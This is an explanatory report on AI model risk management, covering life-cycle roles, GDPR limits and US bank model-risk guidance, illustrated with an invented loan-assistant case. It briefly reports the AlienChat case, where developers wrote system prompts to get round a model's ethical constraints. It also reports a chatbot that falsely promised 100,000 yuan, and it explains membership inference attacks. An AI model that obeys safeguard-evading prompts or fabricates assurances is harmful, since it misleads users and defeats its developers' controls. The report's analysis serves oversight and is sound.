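# Managing the risks of AI models in training, deployment and downstream use

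## What is an AI model's life cycle, and who takes part in it?

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as an answer, a forecast or an image. Most current models learn to do this by training on large collections of examples, rather than from rules written by hand. Managing a model's risks means finding out what harm it could do, reducing that harm and watching for any that remains, from the first collection of training data until the model is switched off.

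A company can use lawful training data, respect the privacy of everyone in it, and still end up with a model that gives false answers, or sell the model for a job it does badly. Other companies may then alter the model or build products on it. As a result, several organisations each control part of the risk without seeing all of it.

### Model, system, risk and control

People often say "model" when they mean the whole product. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found that existing definitions often blur the boundary between a model and a system. The paper proposes drawing that boundary by whether a component consists of trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Under this proposal, a model is those parameters plus the architecture, which specifies how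 to compute with them. An AI system is one or more models together with an interface and whatever else connects them to the outside world. The standing instructions that a firm writes for a chatbot (its "system prompt") and a database that the chatbot searches therefore belong to the system. Extra parameters from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, belong to the model.

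Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction, under which a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

*Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences would be. The text is an excerpt from a voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising. A control is any measure that lowers either the probability or the seriousness, such as a filter, a test, or a rule that a staff member must approve certain answers. Residual risk is what remains after the controls. NIST advises against trying to eliminate it, since some failures will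 happen anyway and the attempt takes effort away from other risks. NIST also says that development and deployment should stop safely where severe harm is already occurring.

This definition explains why the same model can be safe in one use and dangerous in another. Suppose a model gets one factual question in a hundred wrong. An error takes a few minutes to fix if a marketing team is using the model to draft slogans, but it could kill someone if a hospital is using the model to tell patients how many tablets to take. Organisations therefore rank models by what depends on their output as well as by error rate.

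The probability of harm also varies with the use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. Newer models may well have narrowed that gap, but a model's test score for one population is still weak evidence of how well it will work for another.

The rest of the system can also affect how likely a model is to produce harmful output. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companionship chatbot that ran on a large language model (a model trained on text), of producing obscene material. A random sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users contained such material in 3,618 cases, about 29%, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). The court traced the material to system prompts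 that the developers had written to get round the model's ethical constraints. Sun and colleagues note that the court therefore faulted the application, not the underlying model. The developers appealed, so this finding may change. In January 2026 the appeal was waiting for expert opinions on the technology.

### The loan assistant, an invented case

In this invented example, a bank offers its customers a loan-advice assistant, a chat window that explains the bank's loans and estimates repayments but cannot approve anything. A software firm built the assistant on a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task. The model's developer provides access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the firm's software send questions to the model and receive answers without holding a copy of it. The firm wrote the model's instructions and added a search of the bank's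 product documents, which supplies passages that look relevant along with each question. The assistant handles 200,000 conversations a month.

A customer asks whether she can pay off her loan early without extra cost. The answer on her screen is "Yes, you can repay early at any time," but her contract sets a charge of 1% of the balance. She repays 15,000 euros and owes an unexpected 150 euros. If the same mistake occurs in one conversation in a thousand, it affects 200 customers a month and, if each repays the same balance, costs them 30,000 euros in total.

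### From data collection to retirement

Bengio and colleagues divide the life cycle into six stages. Separating out testing, modification by others and retirement gives nine, which is useful because different organisations often make the decisions at different stages. The stages overlap, and developers switch between training and testing many times.

In data collection, the developer gathers examples from the internet, removes duplicates and filters out harmful material. For the loan assistant, the important choice is how much text about lending to include from each country and year. If much of that text describes loans with no early repayment charge, it will affect what the model learns about lending.

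Training starts with pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer, and the developer decides what to reward. If the people who rate answers favour a confident reply over an admission of ignorance, training pushes the model towards confidence.

Before testing a model, the developer can decide which results would hold it back. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls for risk checks to feed into every major decision to proceed or stop. According to NIST's *Audience* (2023), it is best practice for the people who verify a model to be separate from those who build and use it.

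When releasing a model, a developer can keep it on its own computers and sell access through an API, or publish the parameters for anyone to download (an open-weight model). This choice is hard to reverse. With an API, the developer can later correct, restrict or withdraw the model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that developers of open models have less oversight of what others do to their models.

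The next stage, modification, is optional. Williams and colleagues cite typical fine-tuning costs below 1% of the original training cost. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, even when the examples are harmless. For the first version of the loan assistant, the firm decides not to change the parameters, so the developer's test results still describe the model the firm is using.

During integration, the firm building the assistant joins the model to instructions, a search function, filters and a chat window. Sun and colleagues warn that a model which passed rigorous safety assessments can be part of a system that behaves quite differently. Among many other things, the firm has to decide whether the assistant should say so when a search finds nothing, or answer from what the model learned in training.

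At deployment, the bank makes the assistant available to customers and sets limits on what it can do. For example, the bank did not let it approve loans, and could also require it to pass any question about an individual contract to a member of staff.

Anyone monitoring a model has to decide how many conversations to read. Suppose the bank's reviewers check a random 2,000 of the 200,000 conversations each month, or 1%. If 200 of the 200,000 contain a particular mistake, the sample will include two of them on average, and in about 13% of months it will include none.

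Retirement gets the least attention, though *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) lists it, along with procurement and maintenance, among the stages where an organisation needs to look for risk. When the developer retires an old version of its model, the firm has to move the assistant to a newer one, and instructions that worked well with the old version may work differently with the new one. The bank can insist on a fresh round of tests before the switch. If it doesn't, it may learn of any problems from its customers.

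### Who knows what

The developer trains the original model. The software firm is a downstream developer, Williams and colleagues' term for anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another organisation's model, including by building software around it. There are many downstream developers. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by late that year.

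The bank is the deployer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, defines a deployer as an entity that implements AI systems in products or services, whether for use inside an organisation or for customers and the public. The customer is both the user and the affected person, but people can be affected without using the system. For example, a brother who guaranteed her loan could lose money because of a wrong answer, even though he never opened the chat window. Laws such as the AI Act attach different duties to different roles.

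Real supply chains are more complicated than this line of four. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. It describes a network in which one organisation often holds several roles. OpenAI, for example, does research, supplies models and runs a chatbot. Loops are also common, as when data from users is used to improve the model. The map leaves out private deals, so the true network is probably denser. In the invented case, the bank would itself become a downstream developer as soon as it began to fine-tune the model.

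The developer knows how it trained the model, and a bank using the model knows what it is doing with it, but each knows little about the other's part.

| Role | Can see | Can change | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, training methods, its own test results | The parameters, the terms of release, safeguards for all users | The bank's documents, what customers do with answers |
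| Downstream developer (the firm) | Instructions, search function, the model's behaviour through the API | Everything around the model | How the developer trained the model, each customer's circumstances |
| Deployer (the bank) | Its loans, documents, customers and complaints | The documents, the permitted uses, checks by staff, whether the assistant stays on | The training, and often the firm's instructions |
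| Affected person (the customer) | Her contract and the answer on the screen | Whether she acts on it or complains | Nearly everything behind the chat window |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation may be unaware of the risks of an AI system it uses. Suppliers probably withhold what they know for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. The risk may also come from how several suppliers' components interact, and appear only in use. According to *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025), outsiders often have little information beyond the supplier's documentation and public test scores. Much of this is based on reasoning rather than measurement, but Bengio and colleagues cite several studies that found limited and inconsistent disclosure about training data, evaluations and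 safety.

Barrett and colleagues propose that each organisation take on the tasks for which it has the information and the ability, could develop the ability, or is much better placed than others in the chain. Under this principle, the developer should stop the model from reproducing sensitive training data. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that fixing this problem in the model is more reliable than having every downstream firm add its own safeguard. The bank, in turn, should keep loan documents current. However, an organisation could avoid learning about a problem and then claim that it lacked the information to act. The words "could develop the ability" only partly prevent this.

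### One wrong answer, four origins

If the firm recorded the customer's question, the passages the search returned, the instructions in force and the model version, its engineers can replay the conversation and change one part at a time.

If the record shows that the search returned nothing useful, the answer came from the model's training. The model had processed a lot of text about loans without early repayment charges, and it produced a plausible reply. Specialists call such a reply a hallucination when it presents something false as fact. Asking the model the same question without the instructions or documents should reproduce the mistake at least some of the time, but outputs vary, so a single try proves little. Only the developer can retrain the original model, but the firm can have the assistant decline to answer whenever the search finds nothing useful.

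If the search did return the right clause, the firm's instructions may be the problem. Suppose they ask for friendly, one-sentence replies. The clause allows repayment at any time, subject to a 1% charge, but the shortened reply leaves out the charge. When the engineers remove the length limit and ask again, the reply includes it. The developer could not have caught this in its tests because the firm had not yet written the instruction.

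The clause itself may have been out of date. Suppose the bank introduced the charge in March and the customer signed in April, but the folder that the search covers still contains last year's product sheet. The model would have summarised that sheet correctly, and replacing it with the current one would correct the answer. Neither the developer nor the firm had reason to know about the charge, but anyone in the bank's loan department could have told them.

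The last possible cause is the customer's reliance on the reply. The reply may have been correct for the bank's standard loan, but she has a fixed-rate loan and did not mention it. In that case, she lost money because she took a general statement as a ruling on her own contract. Bengio and colleagues describe how users trust incorrect outputs because the wording is fluent and confident, and NIST observes that people often regard AI systems, rightly or wrongly, as more objective than humans. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG recounts an example from June 2025, when a Chinese app gave a user the wrong address for a university campus and then generated a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if the answer proved false. Blaming the customer would overlook the fact that the bank and the firm decide whether the chat window asks which loan she has and whether it shows her the clause beside the answer.

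A fault can also have more than one origin. Suppose last year's sheet ends with the words "valid until February". A customer who saw them would have checked, but the one-sentence limit cuts them off. The bank's staff find the sheet properly dated. The firm tests its instructions on current sheets for loans without a charge and gets short, accurate replies. The customer still loses 150 euros. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* warns that risks from separate suppliers can interact and affect the final system in ways that are hard to deduce. Someone has to test the whole assistant with the bank's real documents to find the fault before a customer does.

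## Which risks remain when privacy and data rights are respected?

The customer who lost 150 euros had no complaint about privacy. The bank was entitled to hold her contract and nobody leaked it, but the assistant still gave her a wrong answer. Data protection law governs how organisations collect and use information about people, so it covers only some of the harms an AI model can cause. Knowing which harms it covers matters because many organisations give responsibility for AI risk to the staff who already handle privacy.

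### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An organisation needs one of six lawful bases to use such data, such as consent, the performance of a contract or "legitimate interests". A company that relies on legitimate interests must name a lawful and specific interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and check that people's own interests and rights do not outweigh it.

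Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organisation has to say why it is collecting data and may not later use it for an incompatible purpose. People can ask for a copy of their data, ask the organisation to correct mistakes and, in some circumstances, have it delete the data. If a planned use is likely to put people at high risk, the organisation must first write a data protection impact assessment, which describes the risks and the measures against them.

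In the invented case, the bank can probably rely on its contract with the customer when it uses her details to answer her questions. Fine-tuning the model on last year's conversations is harder to justify. Customers wrote to the bank about their loans, so the bank would have to show that training a model is compatible with that purpose or find another legal ground. Funta and Kohlenz, in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, note that companies rarely collect customer data to train models but often want to reuse it later. The GDPR also limits how long the bank may keep conversations for monitoring.

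The rules may soon become looser for AI. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on a package of amendments. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new Article 88bis would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interests when they develop or run AI with personal data. Many developers already do this, though its legality is in dispute. The campaign group noyb opposes the change. Its *AI* (2026) reads the text as an automatic assumption that the company's interest wins, and argues that the safeguards the Council added, such as the right to object, would apply anyway. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council did keep the existing definition of personal data. None of this is law yet, and Parliament will probably not settle its position until February 2027.

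### Personal data inside a trained model

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. If a sentence containing someone's name and phone number appears on hundreds of web pages, the model can improve its predictions by reproducing that sentence exactly. It may then complete the sentence for anyone who types the opening words. This is called memorisation. It is more common in larger models and with text that is repeated many times in the training data.

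A model can also reveal information without repeating any text. In a membership inference attack, someone compares the model's confidence on a particular record with its confidence on similar records, then guesses whether that record was in the training data. If all the data came from psychiatric patients, a correct guess that the record was included reveals that its subject was a patient.

The main guidance on how the GDPR applies to such models is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection regulators. According to the opinion, a trained model is not always anonymous, even though it contains numbers instead of names. A model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice, for example, cannot be anonymous. For models that developers did not design to reveal personal data, regulators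 have to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant probability that someone could extract personal data from its parameters or obtain it by asking the model questions, even by accident. Regulators have to consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use.

This test applies to each person in the training data, so a low average risk is not enough. If a model trained on data about 50 million people reveals identifying details about one in every 100,000, a stranger could obtain the details of 500 people.

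Developers can reduce the risk with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training. A number called epsilon limits how much any one person's records can affect the result. With epsilon at 0.1, including those records makes any given result at most about 10.5% more likely. Adding more noise improves privacy but usually makes the model less accurate. Developers can also test their models against known attacks, but the EDPB warns that passing such a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. Regulators may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use. If a developer's documents do not show that its measures worked, a regulator can find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

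Deleting a person's data from a trained model is much harder than deleting it from a database. A bank can remove a customer's row from a table, but training mixes the effects of her data with everyone else's across many parameters, so there is no row to remove. A filter can stop the model from printing her name, but it leaves the parameters unchanged. "Unlearning" methods train the model further to suppress particular information, but it is hard to prove that the information is gone. The surest method is to retrain the model without her data. A firm that used her conversations only for fine-tuning may be able to afford this, since it can go back to the original model and repeat that step. If her data was used to pre-train a large model, the cost of retraining would usually be far out of proportion to one request. A developer that has published the parameters also cannot recall the copies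 that others have downloaded.

### When the original training broke the law

Regulators can fine a developer that trained a model unlawfully, or order it to delete part of the data. If partial deletion is not possible, they can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or even the model, provided the order is proportionate. The EDPB says regulators may consider whether retraining would fix the problem.

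How unlawful training affects later use of a model depends partly on whether personal data remains in it. If personal data remains and the developer runs the model itself, the unlawful training counts against the developer when a regulator weighs its legitimate interests. If another organisation, such as a bank, deploys the model, regulators will ask whether it checked appropriately how the developer obtained the data and whether a court or regulator had already found a breach. The check should be more thorough where the use is riskier for the people whose data was used in training. The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law. Regulators can take this declaration into account, but it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

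If the developer can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training should not affect later use. Regulators can still punish the original breach, and the bank still has duties towards customers whose data it enters. But a developer could break the law in training and end up with a model that others may lawfully use. The EDPB guards against this mainly by not accepting a claim of anonymity without evidence.

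### Harm without a privacy breach

Bad advice from a chatbot can do serious damage even when the company handles the user's data perfectly. Heute's *Klaus vertraute auf ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a 60-year-old Danish man stopped paying rent, allegedly on ChatGPT's advice, and is now homeless and suing OpenAI. This is a tabloid account of a claim he has yet to prove. If it is true, giving him a copy of his conversations or deleting them would not have helped, because the alleged error was about what a tenant can safely do, not about his personal details.

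The GDPR covers some misuse by users. For example, "nudifier" apps turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. An image of an identifiable woman is personal data, so she may have a claim against whoever made or shared it. But that claim arises only after the image exists, and the GDPR does not specifically ban offering the tool. EU legislators addressed the apps themselves through the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that Parliament approved a ban on them in June 2026.

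A model can also fail because someone uses it in a new setting. In the study cited by Bengio and colleagues, models knew far less about everyday culture in Ethiopia than in the US. This is a test result, and nobody has linked it to a specific harm. But a company could launch a tutoring app in Addis Ababa with one of those models and meet every privacy duty, since facts about holidays and food are not personal data. The part of the GDPR closest to this problem is purpose limitation. The EDPB expects developers to describe the type of model, its expected functions and what they already know about where it will be used. A regulator might learn from that description that nobody had planned for use in Ethiopia, but the developer would not have to measure how well the model works there.

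The last group is people whose data played no part in training. heise online's *AI models* describes a company that offers employers software to recognise depressed job applicants by their voices. An employer can use it to guess whether an applicant is depressed even if she supplied no recordings for its training. The GDPR protects her once an employer runs the software on her voice, but until then it gives her no say over who holds the model. The report shows that such a product is on sale, but not that it works or that anyone has lost a job because of it.

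### A purpose that follows the model

*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) proposes giving regulators control at that earlier point. In its hypothetical example, a hospital research group trains a depression-detection model on recordings from psychiatric patients who volunteered to help improve treatment. The group anonymizes the model and sells it to an insurer, which runs it on calls from people applying for cover. Purpose limitation protected the recordings but does not apply to an anonymous model.

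The GDPR applies again when the insurer analyses an applicant's call, but the insurer can ask for consent, and an applicant who refuses may not get insurance. Selling the anonymised recordings instead of the model would have much the same result, because the insurer could use them to train its own. The paper cites UK Biobank, a medical research database that shared anonymised data with insurance companies, as a sign that this danger is real.

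Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules. People could train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone training a model on an existing dataset would have to establish why the data was collected, and train only for a compatible purpose. Both rules would cover anonymous data. Developers would also have to consider possible unintended uses. If any were high-risk, the developers would have to register the model in a public database, and would need a regulator's permission before publishing its parameters. The regulator could require them to offer access through an API instead.

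The proposal addresses a weakness in the current law. Differential privacy can protect the patients in the hospital's study so well that the model falls outside the GDPR. The same model may still estimate whether an applicant who was not in the study is depressed. In this case, better privacy for the patients does not protect the applicant, and it makes the model easier to sell.

The rules are much harder to apply to a general-purpose model. Hardly anyone who wrote the web pages in its training data meant to help train AI, so a strict reading of the rules would forbid the training. If the rules were read loosely, the developer could declare its purpose to be "assistance with text", which would cover both the bank's assistant and a tool for rejecting job applicants.

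Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier rely largely on registration to deal with such models. But almost any capable general-purpose model could help an employer sort job applications, so most would end up on the register, and an employer could not learn from an entry which uses were acceptable. A developer could enforce a model's stated purpose through an API. The purpose would still bind everyone who downloaded an open-weight model, but a regulator would have trouble finding out what they did with it.

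The rules therefore suit specialised models trained on sensitive data, such as the hospital's, better than general-purpose ones. Even for specialised models, much depends on how the purpose is worded. "Medical care" would let the hospital reuse its model to look for signs of Parkinson's disease, while "detecting depression" might not. For general-purpose models, regulating particular uses is more practical, as the AI Act does when it classes a system as high-risk according to its intended purpose. Writing in January 2024, before the Act was final, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier objected that this lets suppliers state the purpose themselves.

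Recent reforms have gone the other way. The UK amended its purpose limitation rule in 2025. Freeths' *Purpose limitation reimagined* describes the regulator's March 2026 guidance as a move towards a more structured framework for reusing data.

### How far the GDPR already reaches

Some specialists think privacy law already addresses many of these risks. A November 2026 analysis from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, is subtitled "Why privacy law, not AI law, will govern AI agents". The GDPR also covers more than Opinion 28/2024 does, since the EDPB expressly left automated decisions and impact assessments out of the opinion.

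The GDPR's accuracy principle requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal data correct. In March 2025 noyb complained to Norway's regulator that ChatGPT had described a Norwegian man as having been convicted of murdering two of his children. The story was false, but it used his full name and resembled parts of his real life. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that such an output counts as personal data if it appears to be fact, but may not if it appears to be fiction. Ireland's regulator, which now has the complaint, was still handling it in October 2026. A decision in noyb's favour would make accuracy a duty for at least some chatbot output about real people.

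The accuracy principle would help the bank's customer less. Either of two sentences could cost her 150 euros, but the principle probably does not cover "This loan has no early repayment charge", which is about a product. It might cover "You can repay your loan without a charge", which is arguably about her.

Courts are ruling on false AI outputs without waiting for data protection regulators. In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai reviews four such cases, two from China and one each from Germany and the US, and finds that courts increasingly hold AI providers responsible. The legal grounds differ, so the cases are better evidence that providers face pressure over false answers than that this pressure comes from privacy law.

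The GDPR's rules on automated decisions go further into what a model does, restricting decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can usually ask for a human to review it. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. That reasoning could apply to a depression score that effectively decides who gets a job, but not to the loan assistant, which cannot approve or refuse anything. An employer could try to avoid the rules by having a manager sign off on each rejection, and a regulator would then have to work out whether the manager had really made a decision.

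Impact assessments have the widest reach of the three because they concern risks to people's rights and freedoms in general. A thorough assessor would ask what happens if the bank's assistant gives a wrong answer about a charge, and who would lose money. However, an organisation must carry out an assessment only when it plans to use personal data, and it largely judges the risks itself. The bank could complete the document without testing any of the assistant's answers.

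### Privacy teams and AI governance

Many privacy teams now have AI governance duties. The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. It reports that 77% of their organisations were working on AI governance and that 59% of privacy functions had gained responsibility for it, though they were not necessarily in charge. About half of AI governance professionals worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams, and the report found no clear best practice for where to put them. Because the IAPP is an association of privacy professionals, it is likely to hear from organisations that take privacy seriously, so the true share across all organisations may be lower.

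Privacy staffing may not have kept up with the workload. *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer, 2024) found that more than 80% of privacy professionals had duties beyond privacy. ISACA, an association for IT governance professionals, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its 2026 report and found a median privacy team of five people, down from eight a year earlier. The respondents may have differed between the two years, so a typical team did not necessarily lose three members.

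According to the IAPP, organisations commonly add questions about AI to their existing privacy assessments. This is a sensible start, because privacy staff already know how to find out what a department is doing with data and to ask about harm before a launch. But 49% of respondents said that a lack of understanding of AI and its underlying technologies made AI governance harder, and 61% said that a lack of tangible metrics made it harder to report on. The methods they already have leave particular things out:

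| Privacy method | How it helps with AI models | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Record of how the organisation uses personal data | Gives a first list of models and the people responsible | Models that use no personal data |
| Impact assessment | Makes staff consider who could be harmed before launch | How often the model is wrong, and for whom |
| Checks on suppliers | Show where data goes and who may keep it | Changes in a model's behaviour after an update |
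| Requests for correction or deletion | Give people a way to report false statements about themselves | Mistakes that nobody notices or reports |

Suppose the bank's product team starts using a model to write the sheets that the loan assistant searches. The team gives it interest rates and contract terms, but no information about customers. The first question on the bank's assessment form is "Does this project use personal data?" The team correctly answers "no", and the form ends there. If the model leaves the 1% charge out of a sheet, the assistant will pass the mistake on to every customer who asks about the charge.

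## How does an organisation decide which models need most control?

The bank needs a list of every model it uses, whatever data each one handles, so that it doesn't miss models like the one that writes its product sheets. It can then work out which could do the most damage and check those most closely. Much of the detailed guidance on how to do this comes from bank regulators, who were concerned about statistical models for credit and pricing long before companies offered chatbots to customers.

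### The model inventory

The usual name for this list is a model inventory. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* describes what the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, looks for in an entry. It includes the model's purpose and type, the data it uses, the other systems it depends on, its risk rating and the people responsible for it. It also includes the state of its validation, a critical check by people independent of the builders that the model suits its intended use. Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers an earlier MAS review of banks, adds the approved scope of use, meaning the purpose and conditions for which the bank has cleared the model. An entry for the loan assistant might look like this:

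| Field | Loan assistant |
|---|---|
| Approved scope | Explains the bank's loans and estimates repayments for customers. May not approve, refuse or change a loan |
| Owner | Head of consumer lending |
| Model | General-purpose model reached through the developer's API, with version number and date of last change |
| Depends on | Search of product documents, some of them written by the product team's model |
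| Data | Customers' questions, product documents |
| Status | In use |
| Rating and last validation | Medium, validated before launch |

The "depends on" line records the link between the assistant and the product team's model. The approved scope matters most when somebody wants to give the assistant a new power, because it shows what the bank agreed to.

Inventories tend to miss models that arrive without a project or a purchase. Suppose the bank bought its recruitment software five years ago, and a routine update from the supplier adds a feature that ranks applicants. The recruiters see the new feature, but the bank signs no new contract, so its purchasing department and risk staff don't hear of it. Tools that staff adopt themselves are even harder to find. An analyst who pastes a draft report into a free chatbot spends no money and needs no approval, and may not think of the chatbot as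 a "model".

*WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), a summary by the compliance firm Waystone, describes MAS's proposals, which included criteria for identifying AI consistently across an institution and an inventory that covers third-party AI. A bank could ask suppliers about AI features at every contract renewal and major update, and search expense claims and network traffic for AI services. Neither method would find a chatbot on an analyst's own phone. Asking staff might, but only if they don't expect to be punished for answering, so a strict ban on unapproved tools can make the bank's inventory less complete.

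### Materiality and inherent risk

On 17 April 2026 the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new guidance on managing the risks of models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules.

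Under SR 26-2, a model's materiality depends on its exposure and purpose. A bank first considers exposure, which is how much its business decisions depend on the model's output. It can often measure this, for example by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. It then considers purpose, generally ranking a model that helps it meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks above one that does neither.

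Inherent risk comes from the model itself. It rises with the model's complexity and the number and importance of its assumptions, and it also depends on the quality of the data. Overall risk combines inherent risk with materiality, but the agencies give no formula or weights for doing this.

Suppose a bank uses a simple formula to predict defaults on $2 billion of mortgages, and a complicated neural network to choose when to send marketing emails. The mortgage formula deserves far more attention, even though the neural network has the higher inherent risk, because a badly timed email would only go unread. For the email model, the bank may need to do little more than list it, monitor its performance and notice if its use changes. A good model can also become risky when someone misapplies it, for example by using the mortgage formula on loans to restaurants.

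Higher-ranked models warrant more rigorous checking, and SR 26-2 calls the core of this "effective challenge". The people who do it need expertise, independence and enough standing to get things changed. A statistician whose bonus depends on the launch date lacks independence, while an outside reviewer with no access to senior managers may find a serious fault but be unable to stop the launch. The agencies judge validation by the rigour of the review rather than by how the bank is organised, so a small bank could use a qualified colleague from another department. Banks normally validate a model before first use. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the bank should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

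Banks should also assess the combined risk of their models, because models can share data, assumptions or methods. Suppose three models each have a 1% chance of failing badly in a given month. All three would fail together about once in a million months if the failures were independent, but about once in a hundred months if every failure came from the same faulty forecast of house prices. Models that each look tolerable can therefore pose a serious risk together, which a bank will miss if it rates them one at a time.

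### What changed from 2011

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017. The older guidance already included effective challenge and aggregate risk. The new definition of a model is narrower because it requires the method to be complex. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with many models, or unusually complex ones, may need it too. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew several related documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models and the OCC handbook's booklet on model risk.

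The agencies state that failing to follow SR 26-2 will not result in supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) words this more carefully, referring to non-compliance "alone". A footnote in SR 26-2 explains that regulators may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore cannot criticise a bank just for having no model inventory, but may well have grounds to object if the bank has also been lending heavily on the output of a model that nobody checked.

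It is unclear how much freedom this gives banks. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though regulators had called it guidance. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and monitor their AI. There is also political pressure for tougher supervision. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called for regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for supervisors to criticise banks.

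### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

In another footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as sending payments, because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine-learning models remain in scope. If the invented bank were a large American one, SR 26-2 would probably cover a statistical spam filter on its mail server but not the loan assistant.

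There are good reasons for caution. SR 26-2 relies partly on outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what later happened. If a model predicted that 3% of borrowers would default and 4% did, the bank can measure the error. A language model's answer about early repayment may be worded differently on each try, and no later figure shows whether it was right. The American Banker article argues that rigidly applying the old framework to large language models created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment. Stanley (2026) notes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators have signalled that rapid change makes definitive guidance impractical.

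Stanley also insists that banks must still address the risks, and under the footnote they choose suitable controls according to their own risk practices. That is demanding for a bank using its first chatbot. The American Banker article supports removing a framework that does not fit but warns against putting nothing in its place. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies.

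The argument for exclusion from SR 26-2 applies to outcomes analysis, and perhaps to checking a model's design when the developer keeps it secret, but hardly to listing models, ranking them by what depends on their output, or having an independent expert challenge them. A bank can do all three with a chatbot, so the agencies could have kept those principles in force while they worked out how to test one.

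By June 2026, bank regulators were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use.

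In November the OCC (2026) filled more of the gap with a framework for its examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. The OCC suggests classifying a use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank gives the AI and how closely people oversee it, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rule-following program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, such as whether the bank can reverse a decision and what the system has permission to do. The law firm also points out that the framework creates no new expectations for banks, but they can use it to see what an examiner might ask.

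In April the agencies also promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The law firm Orrick (2026) still described this as a plan in May, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

### Singapore and India

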